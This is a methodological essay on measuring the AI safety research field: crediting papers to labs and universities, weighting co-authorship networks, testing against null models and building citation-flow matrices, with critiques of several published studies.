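That ranking also treats companies more strictly than other organisations. A company gets credit for a paper only if its authors led the work, so a single DeepMind author among university researchers isn't enough. A fellowship programme such as MATS gets credit even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. By design, the classifier was also lenient with other non-corporate institutions, and it credited Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored. According to the post, DeepMind's and Anthropic's shares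 would rise significantly if their secondary authors counted too. Only six papers separate first and third place, so the order at the top may result from the crediting rule.

Missing data could also change the results. The search missed roughly 10% of affiliations. If these were spread evenly, the full counts would rise to about 119 for DeepMind, 82 for OpenAI and 57 for Anthropic, and the order would stay the same. In the ranking by leading institution, 10% is about five papers for each organisation, which is more than the difference between MATS and Mila. The missing affiliations are probably not spread evenly, though. The post's example is a mentorship credit deep in an appendix, and the search seems more likely to miss a fellowship programme this way than an author's employer.

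Both rankings cover only organisations on a list drawn up by the dataset's makers, and only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could read in full had a confirmed link to a listed organisation. ETO's *AI safety* page also uses full counting, but with a much broader definition of safety and a wider range of institutions. For 2019 to 2024, it puts Carnegie Mellon first with 646 articles and Tsinghua second with 588. Microsoft has 326. The ten leading companies include Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Rankings can therefore differ even when they use the same counting rule, so each should state which papers and institutions it covers.

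### How much fractional counting shrinks a sample

Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting and gave each author one affiliation. If an author listed any of the eleven companies and universities in the study, they assigned the author to that institution. Otherwise they used the first affiliation listed. Someone at both Oxford and Google DeepMind would count entirely for DeepMind, because Oxford was not in the study. They don't say how they would assign someone at both Stanford and OpenAI, which were both in the study.

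This prevents double counting, but it favours the eleven institutions over all others. If the lab in the ten-author example were in the study and the university were not, the lab would get 0.4 instead of 0.35. The difference is small on one paper, but it is always in the same direction, so it won't cancel out over thousands of papers.

Fractional counting cut their totals by almost half:

| Papers | Unadjusted | Fractional | Fall |
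|---|---|---|---|
| University safety | 795 | 438 | 45% |
| Company safety | 383 | 255 | 33% |
| Other university generative AI | 6,104 | 3,140 | 49% |
| Other company generative AI | 2,157 | 1,272 | 41% |
| *All* | *9,439* | *5,105* | *46%* |

Strauss and colleagues describe the fall as "around two-fifths", which slightly understates it. Much of the lost credit belongs to co-authors at institutions outside the study. Some of the fall may come from removing duplicates. The researchers kept a separate record for each institution on a paper, so a paper by Stanford and MIT could count twice in the unadjusted total.

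Fractional counting reduced the companies' totals less than the universities'. Dividing the fractional count by the unadjusted one gives an institution's average share of the authors on its papers, which for safety is 67% at the companies and 55% at the universities. The companies' safety papers are therefore more often in-house work. This can be consistent with the conference data, where DeepMind led well under half of its papers, because an institution can supply most of a paper's authors without leading it. The website research in Strauss and colleagues' data probably also has fewer outside authors than conference papers do.

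Fractional counting lowers the universities' share of safety papers from 67% to 63%, so in this sample universities produce most of them under either counting rule.

### Which rule to use

Full counting is the right way to count the papers two institutions have written together, but it is a bad way to measure the strength of ties across a whole network, because a paper with $n$ institutions creates $n(n-1)/2$ links. A position paper signed by people at thirty institutions would create 435 links, as many as 435 papers by two institutions each.

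A few papers with many institutions can distort a co-authorship map. In *Constructing bibliometric networks*, Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016) mapped co-authorship among 750 universities using 1.28 million papers from 2014. Only 702 papers, or 0.05%, had authors at more than 20 of the universities, but they produced 62% of the links. With full counting, where every link has a weight of 1, most universities fell into one big group. When each link from a paper with $n$ universities was instead given a weight of $1/(n-1)$, so that every paper counted equally for each university on it, the universities separated largely by country. Leaving out the 702 papers had much the same effect. A map of safety research should use these weights, and also provide the number of joint papers for any pair of institutions that looks important.

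The main figure for output should be the fractional count by author. Waltman and van Eck consider fractional counting essential for comparing organisations, and *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) finds that most studies comparing it with full counting favour it. One reason is that full counting inflates average citations when joint papers are cited more than others. Suppose a lab and a university each write one paper alone, with 10 citations each, and write a third together that has 40. The three papers average 20 citations. Full counting gives both institutions an above-average score of $(10+40)/2=25$, while fractional counting gives both $(10+0.5\times40)/1.5=20$.

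For citation flow, the analyst should divide the credit on both sides of each citation. Suppose the ten-author paper cites a paper by one university researcher and four lab researchers. The citing paper is 0.65 university and 0.35 lab, and the cited paper is 0.2 university and 0.8 lab. Multiplying the shares splits the citation four ways:

| Citing group | To universities | To labs |
|---|---|---|
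| Universities | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Labs | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The four cells add up to one citation. Full counting between institutions would put a 1 in every cell and turn one citation into four. If a paper from 20 institutions cited a paper from 10 others, full counting would record 200 citations, and a few large collaborations could dominate the results.

Counting papers by lead institution is useful mainly for showing who starts and runs projects. The test of leadership needs to be the same for companies, universities and fellowship programmes. This should not be the only count, because it leaves out every junior partner.

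A study of the labs should report full and fractional counts side by side. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), a ranking of 500 universities, offers both, but its makers prefer fractional counting for comparing universities. If a lab has 100 papers by full counting and 20 by fractional counting, its people typically make up a fifth of the authors, and most of the work involves outsiders. A lab with a full count of 25 and the same fractional count works mostly alone. The first lab has far more contact with the rest of the field, which the fractional count alone would not show.

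## Building and reading a co-authorship network

Once an analyst has every paper's authors and affiliations, drawing an edge between each pair of co-authors is easy. A five-author paper produces 10 edges and a fifty-author paper produces 1,225. Deciding which names belong to the same person and how much each edge should count is harder, and both decisions affect how close the labs seem to the rest of the field.

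### Telling people apart

In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman mapped co-authorship in physics, biomedicine and computer science from 1995 to 1999. He identified authors both by surname and first initial, which can merge two people into one, and by surname and all initials, which can split one person into two if some papers leave out a middle initial. In the biomedical database, the first method gave 1.09 million authors and the second 1.52 million.

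For a study of the labs, merging two people is a worse mistake than splitting one. If one Wei Zhang works at a lab and another at a university, merging them creates an imaginary person who has written with both groups, and any measure of how well people connect groups will rank this person highly. Using affiliations to tell the two apart would split a researcher who moved from Berkeley to Anthropic into two people and remove a real link between the university and the lab. Newman, who had addresses at two institutions himself, ruled out this method. Shared co-authors and personal identifiers such as ORCID numbers are safer clues.

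Newman also used a five-year period so that the network would stay roughly the same throughout. The Columbia students' network in *What holds AI safety together* covers 2015 to 2025, which is long enough for one person to have worked at a university, a nonprofit and a lab, and it keeps the links from each job. Separate maps for earlier and later years would help, but 200 papers are too few to divide many times.

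### Weighting the links between authors

If every edge has the same weight, papers with long author lists dominate the network. In Newman's unweighted physics network, the people with the shortest average distance to everyone else were always experimentalists, who work in large groups. He therefore gave each pair of authors on an $n$-author paper a weight of $1/(n-1)$, as if each scientist divided their time equally among the other authors. He added up the weights from all the papers a pair had written together. In his example, two people share three papers with four, two and three authors, so their link has a weight of $1/3+1+1/2=11/6$.

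With these weights, experimentalists no longer dominated. One high-energy theorist with only three collaborators came fifth out of about eight thousand, because those links were strong and the collaborators were themselves well connected.

The Columbia students credit their weights to Newman, but they use $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ where Newman uses $1/(n-1)$, with $n$ the number of authors on a paper. Each author has $n-1$ co-authors, so under Newman's rule a paper adds $(n-1)\times 1/(n-1)=1$ to each author's total, however long the author list. Under the students' rule it adds $\sqrt{n-1}$, so papers with larger teams add more.

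| Rule | Each link, 5 authors | Each author's total, 5 authors | Each link, 50 authors | Each author's total, 50 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Students: $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ | 0.50 | 2 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Newman: $1/(n-1)$ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

Under Newman's rule, the links from the fifty-author paper have 10 times the total weight of those from the five-author paper, which makes sense because it has ten times as many authors. The students' rule gives them 35 times the weight, so it only partly achieves the students' aim of stopping papers with many authors from overwhelming the network. Where labs list whole teams on in-house papers, the extra weight falls on links between colleagues, which could make lab authors look more tightly clustered than they would under Newman's rule.

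The choice of weighting rule can also change who appears to connect people. Newman treated the distance between two co-authors as 1 divided by the weight of their link. Suppose two people are on the same fifty-author paper, and a chain of ten two-author papers also connects them. The chain's length is 10 under either rule. Under Newman's rule the direct link's length is 49, so the shortest path follows the chain and the people along it count as go-betweens. Under the students' rule the direct link's length is only 7, so it is the shortest path and the people in the chain don't count. The students don't say whether they used weights when they looked for go-betweens.

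### Weighting the links between institutions

A network of institutions doesn't show links between people at the same institution, so a paper by forty people at OpenAI adds no edges. It only makes OpenAI's node bigger, because the students size each node by its number of papers.

If a paper has $a$ authors from one institution and $b$ from another, the students give the link between the institutions a weight of $\ln(1+a\times b)$, so that a collaboration with more points of contact counts as stronger. For a ten-author paper, the rule works as intended, giving a 5–5 split a weight of $\ln 26=3.26$ and a 9–1 split a weight of $\ln 10=2.30$.

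| Authors from each institution | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.69 |
| 9 and 1 | 2.30 |
| 5 and 5 | 3.26 |
| 30 and 1 | 3.43 |
| 25 and 25 | 6.44 |

But the weight also grows with the number of authors. A paper with 30 lab authors and one professor gets more weight than a collaboration between two teams of five. If the weights add up across papers, nine papers by one person from each side get a total weight of 6.24, slightly less than one paper by 25 people from each side. The nine papers are probably better evidence of a lasting relationship.

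Large papers therefore lose weight in the students' author network and gain it in their institution network. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this problem for universities by using weights of $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of institutions on the paper. Anyone who prefers to give large teams more weight should at least check whether the main results hold under a different weighting rule.

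### Measuring position and mixing

A component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along edges. Most co-authorship networks have one very large component and many tiny ones.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. If $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between nodes $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, then

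$$B(v)=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Suppose five people at a lab write one paper, five people at a university write another, and an eleventh person is an author on both. There are $5\times5=25$ pairs of one lab author and one university author, and every path between the two people in a pair passes through the eleventh person, who therefore has a betweenness of 25. Everyone else has 0. A person can therefore have high betweenness after writing only two papers.

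Eigenvector centrality depends on how central a node's partners are. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$, the scores $x$ satisfy

$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. An institution gets a high score by working often with others that have high scores. Papers it writes alone have no effect.

Homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same group. On its own it can mislead, because it depends on the sizes of the groups. If 90% of authors are academics and people choose co-authors at random, about 82% of edges will still join two people from the same sector. The assortativity coefficient corrects for this in the same way that Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If $h$ is the homophily and $e$ is the homophily expected when the ends of the edges pair up at random, then

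$$r=\frac{h-e}{1-e}$$

A value of 0 means that the groups mix as much as chance would produce, and 1 means that they never mix.

Some analysts use the same name for a different measure, degree assortativity, which shows whether nodes with many partners tend to link to each other. According to *Convexity in scientific collaboration networks* (2018), Newman found it was positive in every field he studied.

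### What the Columbia students found

Over 95% of the 1,815 authors in the students' network, and 95.6% of the 363 institutions, belong to one large component. The students read the author figure as a sign of a densely connected community, but it is only slightly above the range in Newman's networks, where the largest component held between 57% and 93% of authors. Long author lists help create large components, since two nine-author papers that share one author connect seventeen people. Newman's network with the longest lists, about nine names per paper, had 89% of its authors in the largest component, and the students' papers have even more authors on average. The students also searched for papers by prominent researchers, so many of the 200 papers were bound to have authors in common.

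The most interesting finding is that authors who list more than one institution across the corpus make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them changed jobs mid-career rather than going from graduate school into industry. Academics are also overrepresented among the authors with the highest betweenness.

These percentages seem inconsistent. A quarter of the 1,815 authors is 454, and 60% of those is 272, but 10% of all the authors is only 181. Most authors probably have a betweenness of exactly zero, which would explain the gap by leaving far fewer than a quarter above the cut-off. An author with only one paper in the corpus always scores zero, because all their co-authors already have edges to one another.

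This also weakens the finding. An author needs at least two papers to have any betweenness, and also to list different affiliations on different papers. Suppose 300 authors have two or more papers, and 180 of them have changed affiliation. Then 60% of the potential go-betweens would have several affiliations even if changing jobs did nothing to connect people. A fairer test would compare single-affiliation and multiple-affiliation authors who have written the same number of papers. The students may still be right, since people who move gain new colleagues, but their published figures can't separate the effect of moving from that of publishing more.

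Among institutions, elite universities have the highest eigenvector centrality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the three institutions with the most papers, but they rank much lower in centrality, and the students conclude that the labs are "surprisingly insular".

They also report an assortativity of 0.087 and take it as evidence that collaboration between institutions holds the field together. They don't say which kind they measured. If it is assortativity by sector, institutions choose partners from other sectors almost as often as they would by chance. For example, if chance would put 50% of links within a sector, the actual figure would be about 54%. If it is degree assortativity, it doesn't measure whether sectors mix.

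A low value by sector is hard to reconcile with the students' description of dense clusters of similar institutions, because such clusters should raise it. But labs could still be insular. Papers written entirely inside a lab add no edges between institutions, so labs could write 90% of their papers alone and the value would still be low if they spread the rest evenly across sectors.

The students interpret all this as a "trading zone", in which institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining independent. This is plausible, but co-authorship can support only part of it. Shared papers suggest that knowledge moved between people. They don't show who paid for the work or supplied the computers, let alone who gained legitimacy from it. The papers' acknowledgements would be a better source on money and computing power.

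Readers objected that the corpus was small and selective. One suggested that fellowship programmes could explain why universities look so central, because they use mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that the universities' centrality might be an artefact, since fellows may list the university where they study even when they do the work elsewhere.

A layout program usually places the nodes by balancing thousands of links at once, so two institutions can end up side by side because they share partners, even if they have never written a paper together. The weight of the link between them is better evidence of collaboration than their positions. Another reader noticed that Anthropic sits near Oxford on the map and DeepMind near Berkeley, and suggested cultural reasons for both, but shared partners could also explain these positions.

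The students would like to compare AI safety with another field, perhaps capabilities research or an emerging technology with strong industry ties, such as blockchain mechanism design. A more distant field would better test whether AI safety is unusual in depending on people who connect different sectors.

### Comparing the network with chance

Even without a second field for comparison, an analyst can use a null model to compare a network with randomised versions of itself. The analyst scrambles one feature of the data, keeps the rest and recalculates the measure, repeating this many times. If the scrambled networks often give the same result as the real one, the result needs no special explanation.

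Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to compare safety researchers with ethics researchers. They did not examine the labs, but their methods would also work for comparing safety researchers with the labs. From 20,690 authors they kept the 4,564 with at least two papers. Using keywords, they classified 1,233 of these as purely safety authors, 1,003 as purely ethics authors and the other 2,328 as mixed.

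They report a homophily of 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the three figures have different denominators. For every 100 edges between a safety author and an ethics author, their percentages imply about 277 edges within safety and 214 within ethics. Then

$$\text{safety}=\frac{277}{277+100}=73.5\% \qquad \text{ethics}=\frac{214}{214+100}=68.2\%$$

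$$\text{overall}=\frac{277+214}{277+214+100}=83.1\%$$

The 100 cross-field edges count against safety and again against ethics, but only once in the overall figure.

This calculation gives 83.1% only if Roytburg and Miller ignored every edge to a mixed author. The mixed group is 51% of the network, so the claim that over four in five collaborations stay within one field applies only to links among specialists. Those specialists are certainly separate, since the same edge counts give an assortativity of about 0.66, far above the students' 0.087. Even if the students measured mixing by sector, the comparison is rough because their figure is for institutions rather than people.

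Roytburg and Miller used two null models, each with 1,000 random versions. The first keeps the network and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they link to. Homophily in the real network was well above what either model produced.

The two null models make another of Roytburg and Miller's findings less impressive. The 1% of authors with the most links, whom they describe as a small elite connecting the fields, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths when the labels are shuffled, and on 38.3% when the links are rewired. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics, because a few well-connected people lie on most of the shortest paths between any two groups in this network. Newman found something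 similar in physics, where on average 64% of the shortest paths to a scientist went through a single collaborator.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the authors with the most links. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% after they removed 400 authors, so the share of links that cross between fields fell by almost half, from 16.9% to 9.3%. This is reasonable evidence that well-connected authors do a lot to connect the two fields.

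They then used removal to argue that these connections are fragile, and that they decay much faster than in the null models. Their own figures for the share of paths through the top 5% of authors don't support this:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share falls by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. The paths through the top 1% vanish in all three when 100 authors are removed. Removing the best-connected people would damage almost any network, and judging by the fall in the share, the real one holds up better than the random ones.

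The choice of null model can also exaggerate a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The appendix to the preprint of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors are slightly closer to safety authors than to one another. The average for the three kinds of pair, weighted by their numbers, is about 19%. The higher baseline of 21.5% suggests that the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who probably have more connections. Against a baseline of 19%, the gap between the fields is much smaller.

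### Are the labs insular?

The students infer that the labs are insular from their low eigenvector centrality, but a lab can have a low score for other reasons. Suppose three universities, A, B and C, have written 20 papers with each other in every pairing. Lab X works mostly with eight small nonprofits that have no other partners, and Lab Y works only with University A. With joint papers as the weights and University A's score set at 1, the labs compare as follows:

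| | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total papers | 100 | 100 |
| Papers with nonprofits | 80 | 0 |
| Papers with University A | 1 | 20 |
| Papers with outside co-authors | 81 | 20 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Lab Y is far more insular, but its eigenvector centrality is more than ten times as high because its only partner is central. A low score means that a lab works little with the most central institutions, not that it works little with outsiders.

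A direct measure would be the share of a lab's papers with at least one outside co-author, which the students could calculate from the data they already have. Rough estimates from other studies suggest that the labs are less closed than the students' map implies.

In the data from the three machine-learning conferences, another organisation led 65 of Google DeepMind's 107 safety papers. So around 60% of its papers probably had outside co-authors, even before counting outsiders on the papers it led. This estimate could be a little too high, because a fellowship programme could be credited with leading a paper just because the paper acknowledged it.

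Strauss and colleagues say in a footnote, without giving a number, that they found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between their five companies and six universities. However, their totals set a lower limit on the share of company safety papers with outside co-authors of any kind. Fractional counting implies that outsiders make up about a third of the authors on the companies' average safety paper. Every company paper has at least one company author, so more than a third of the papers must have outside co-authors, assuming that fractional counting lowered the total only because of shared authorship. If outsiders are half the authors on a typical joint paper, about two thirds of the papers are joint. Many of these co-authors may work at institutions outside the study, which would explain why the researchers found so few links between the companies and universities they chose.

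*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) sorts preprints from AI research as a whole by the kinds of institution listed on them. In 2025, 7,441 had both company and academic authors and 2,594 had only company authors, so 74% of the papers involving a company also involved academics, down from 78% in 2021. More than a third of the 2025 papers had no clear affiliation, but adding these in the proportions found in a hand-checked sample of 50 raises the 2025 share only to 76%.

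Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless conclude that collaboration between companies and academia is suppressed, because it is well below what their null model predicts. The model treats every team as a random draw of authors. If a share $p_A$ of all authors are academics and $p_I$ work in industry, a paper with $k$ authors has both kinds with probability

$$P(k)=1-p_A^k-p_I^k$$

If 80% of authors are academics, a paper with five randomly drawn authors has a $1-0.8^5-0.2^5=67\%$ chance of including both academics and non-academics. If only 30% of five-author papers are mixed in this way, the ratio of real to expected collaboration is 0.45.

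Random teams are a very demanding standard, since people mostly write papers with nearby colleagues. Almost any two groups of employers would fall below it, including two halves of the university system. The model also assumes that half the authors on every mixed paper come from industry. If the real share is smaller, the model overestimates the number of industry authors and predicts too many mixed papers. The low ratio shows that company and academic researchers don't mix freely, but not that companies are unusually closed.

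Some lower figures are easy to misread because they have a different denominator. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two AI conferences and found that 1,919, or 9%, had both company and academic authors. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that 11% of machine-learning papers from 2020 to 2024 involved collaboration with industry, while the share for research on the web and information retrieval has stayed between 40% and 60%. These are shares of all papers, most of which may have no company author, so a field could have a share of 9% even if every company paper had an academic co-author. Yamauchi and Katsurai also found that academics led most of the joint papers, which matches DeepMind's record in safety.

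Whether 60% or 74% counts as insular depends on what is normal for other institutions. In Strauss and colleagues' data, about 45% of the authors on the universities' average safety paper are outsiders, compared with a third for the companies. A better test would be to calculate the share of papers with outside co-authors for every institution in a safety corpus, then compare the three labs with randomly chosen groups of three institutions that publish about as much. If the labs ranked near the bottom, the students would have good evidence that the labs are insular.

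## Measuring citation flow between safety research and the labs

Citations can show that safety research depends on a lab's work even when the lab has no outside co-authors. Such a lab would look isolated on a co-authorship map, even if it wrote half of what safety researchers read. To measure this dependence, an analyst builds a flow matrix, a table in which each row is a citing group, each column is a cited group, and each cell counts the citations from one to the other.

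### Filling in the matrix

The analyst labels every citing paper and every cited work as lab or outside, and as safety or capabilities, then adds each reference to the matching cell. If a paper has both lab and outside authors, fractional counting splits its citations among several cells. Here is an invented year of AI research:

| Citing group | To lab safety | To lab capabilities | To outside safety | To outside capabilities | Total made |
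|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety | 1,200 | 1,400 | 500 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Lab capabilities | 500 | 12,500 | 300 | 12,700 | 26,000 |
| Outside safety | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Outside capabilities | 1,400 | 49,000 | 1,600 | 108,000 | 160,000 |
| *Total received* | *4,600* | *65,400* | *4,400* | *125,600* | *200,000* |

A citation points from the row to the column, and knowledge moves the opposite way. This is easy to get backwards. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) at one point uses industry's citations of academic papers to measure knowledge flowing from industry to academia.

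The raw counts mostly reflect the size of each group, so the analyst has to normalise them. Dividing each cell by its row total shows how a group's references are distributed. Outside safety papers direct 15% of their references to lab safety papers, 25% to lab capabilities papers, 20% to other outside safety papers and 40% to outside capabilities papers. In total, 40% of their references go to lab papers and 65% go to capabilities papers.

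Dividing each citation count by its column total shows who cites a group's work. The 2,500 references from safety papers written outside the labs to the labs' capabilities papers are a quarter of all references in those safety papers, but less than 4% of the citations the capabilities papers receive. Safety researchers outside the labs could depend heavily on the labs' capabilities teams while being a small part of their audience.

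The two safety rows should stay separate. In the example, 65% of the references in the labs' own safety papers are to lab work. Merging these papers with the outside papers would raise the labs' share of references from 40% to 47%, but only because the labs cite themselves.

Some references fit none of the four columns. Suppose the outside safety papers list 12,500 works in total, 2,500 of which are philosophy papers, statistics textbooks or papers with no recorded affiliation. The labs' share is then 32% of all references, or 40% of those the analyst could classify. Either figure is fine if the analyst states which one it is and calculates every row the same way.

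The analyst can fill some gaps by looking up where an author worked in the year the cited paper came out. Zhao and colleagues did this, checked some papers by hand, and identified institutions for 466,856 of 479,923 references (97%). They then kept only universities, healthcare institutions and companies, dropping the nonprofits, government bodies and research facilities that make up about 13% of the cited works' affiliations. Leaving nonprofits out of a study of AI safety would remove an important part of the field outside the labs and make the labs' share look larger.

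Long reference lists can also distort a row, since a survey with 400 references counts as much as ten papers with 40 each. The analyst can check for this by calculating the labs' share of each paper's references and averaging those shares.

The 10,000 references are also weaker evidence than 10,000 independent ones would be, because they come from only about 250 papers, and a paper that cites one lab work is likely to cite several. If the labs' share of references varies between papers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% margin of error on the average share is about $1.96\times20/\sqrt{250}=2.5$ points. If the references were independent, it would be only 1 point.

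### Choosing a baseline

Whether 40% is a lot depends on what we compare it with. If the labs wrote 10% of the papers available to cite, outside safety papers cite them four times as often as we would expect from that share. But AI researchers of all kinds cite the labs heavily. In the example, the labs receive 70,000 of the 200,000 citations, or 35%, so their share of citations from outside safety papers is only $40/35 \approx 1.14$ times their share overall.

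These two ratios come from the same data but could support opposite conclusions. AI papers as a whole cite the labs at 3.5 times the labs' share of papers, and safety papers cite them at 1.14 times that rate ($3.5\times1.14=4$). So safety researchers share most of the fourfold preference with other AI researchers.

The labs' citations to themselves inflate the 35% norm. Without the two lab rows, 54,400 of the remaining 170,000 citations (32%) go to the labs, and the ratio rises to 1.25.

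Subject matters too. *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?* (2026) points to earlier research showing that citation and self-citation habits differ between research areas, which is a good reason to calculate the baseline within a topic. In the example, the labs receive 51% of all citations to safety papers but only 34% of those to capabilities papers. Outside safety papers make 3,500 references to safety work and 6,500 to capabilities work, so at the usual rates the labs would get

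$$3{,}500\times\frac{4{,}600}{9{,}000}+6{,}500\times\frac{65{,}400}{191{,}000}\approx4{,}015$$

They actually get 4,000, and the special preference for the labs disappears.

| Baseline | Expected lab share | Ratio for outside safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' share of citable papers | 10% | 4.00 |
| Labs' share of all AI citations | 35% | 1.14 |
| Labs' share of citations from outside papers | 32% | 1.25 |
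| Labs' share of citations within each subject | 40% | 1.00 |

The same comparison works for a single cell. If $F_{ij}$ is the number of citations from group $i$ to group $j$, $F_i$ is the total that $i$ makes, $F_j$ is the total that $j$ receives and $F$ is the grand total, then

$$R_{ij}=\frac{F_{ij}\,F}{F_i\,F_j}$$

For outside safety papers, the ratio is 6.5 for lab safety and 0.76 for lab capabilities, so they cite the labs' safety teams far more than AI papers usually do and the labs' capabilities teams somewhat less. The overall ratio of 1.14 does not show this difference.

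Safety research makes 40% of its references to the labs. This is the first figure to consider, because it measures how much the field draws on the labs regardless of how often other fields cite them. Comparing it with the baselines shows whether safety researchers are unusual. The fairest baseline is probably capabilities papers from outside the labs, which make 31.5% of their references to the labs.

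*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, by Gnewuch and colleagues, offers two ready-made measures. The Citation Preference Ratio (CPR) divides the citations a group receives by the number it would receive if citations were proportional to the number of papers. The ratio of 4 uses this baseline. Outgoing Relative Citational Prominence (ORCP) is the share of one group's references that go to a target, minus the average share across all citing groups.

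ORCP gives every citing group equal weight, regardless of size. In the example, the four groups make 65%, 50%, 40% and 31.5% of their references to the labs, for an average of 46.6%. Outside safety papers, at 40%, therefore score $40-46.6=-6.6$ points and seem to neglect the labs. The average is this high because lab safety, with 4,000 references, counts as much as outside capabilities, with 160,000.

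### Time windows

The Columbia students left out citations partly because of the papers' differing ages. Age is a serious problem when counting citations received, since older papers have had longer to collect them. But it hardly affects the rows of a flow matrix, because a paper's reference list is complete when it is published.

The rows also need dates because Anthropic did not exist before 2021, and a matrix that pools papers from 2019 to 2026 includes some that could not have cited it. A separate matrix for each citing year avoids this.

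The baseline should reflect the publication years of the references. Suppose the labs wrote 4% of citable papers published before 2020 and 14% of those published since, for an overall share of 10%. If 80% of a safety paper's references are to work from 2020 onwards, the expected lab share is $0.8\times14+0.2\times4=12\%$. The ratio of observed to expected lab share then falls from 4 to 3.3.

Splitting references by age also helps address the dispute over whether safety research needs continued progress in capabilities. The analyst can count references to capabilities papers from the previous two or three years separately from older ones. That window suits AI, where Gnewuch and colleagues found that papers most often cite work from two years earlier. The analyst should date each cited work from its first public version, so that a 2023 preprint published at a conference in 2024 counts as 2023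 work.

Gnewuch and colleagues also found that references averaged 4.8 years old in industry-funded papers, 4.9 in papers with public or nonprofit funding and about 5.1 in papers with no recorded funding. The "recency bias" in their title therefore amounts to three or four months, which gives little reason to expect the references in lab and university safety papers to differ much in age.

Columns need a fixed window, such as the citations each paper receives in its first five years. Five years would be too long for safety research, because the three machine-learning conferences accepted only 66 of their 2,328 safety papers before 2022. Even a two-year window would limit the analysis to the 585 papers accepted by the end of 2024.

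### Self-citation

*Self-Citations in Academic Excellence* (2025) describes how self-citation links new findings to the results they build on, but warns that too much of it can inflate a paper's apparent influence. Self-citation is also a problem in a flow matrix, because a team citing its own work isn't evidence that knowledge has moved between groups.

Joint papers make this worse. Suppose a team with 65% of its members at a university and 35% at a lab cites its own previous paper, which has the same split. Fractional counting records $0.65\times0.35\approx0.23$ of a citation from the university to the lab, even though the team only cited itself.

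The usual remedy is to remove every reference to a paper that shares an author with the citing paper. In the example, suppose this removes 1,000 references from the outside safety row, 150 of them to the labs, and 800 from the lab safety row, 750 of them to the labs.

| Citing group | Lab share, all references | Lab share, self-citations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside safety | 40% | 43% |
| Lab safety | 65% | 58% |

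Removing references that share even one author with the citing paper shrinks the gap between the two rows from 25 points to 15, so 40% of the gap came from people citing themselves. But this filter is severe for papers with 80 authors and will remove more from labs that list whole teams, so both versions of the matrix are worth publishing.

Removing authors' citations of their own papers still leaves citations between colleagues. If an Anthropic paper cites another by different people at the company, the analyst should keep the citation in the lab row but also show what share of that row's citations stay within the same company. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the labs cite one another or mostly cite their own papers.

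### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have filled in this matrix for AI safety. For future work, the makers of the dataset of 2,328 conference papers suggest checking whether papers from established safety organisations cite independent ones, and tracing the citation flow.

The closest studies within the field compare safety with ethics. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted shared papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model's scores to classify 95.4% of papers as disengaged from the other field. Someone could adapt this scoring to the labs, but the model had limited agreement with the researchers' own first scores, so its scores should probably supplement a count of references rather than replace it.

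The remaining evidence comes from citation totals for the labs' safety papers and from studies of AI research as a whole. The wider studies are also dated, with data ending between 2020 and 2022. By the end of 2022, the three conferences had accepted only 114 of the 2,328 safety papers. The wider studies can help set a baseline for AI research, but they contain very little of the safety research that people now argue about.

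### Citation totals for the labs' safety papers

The study by Strauss and colleagues is the closest in subject and reports citation totals for safety papers. Anthropic has the most citations, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies have far more citations than the universities, and most of that lead comes from work on alignment and on testing models.

For generative AI as a whole, the five companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations, after the researchers split the credit for joint work.

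| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

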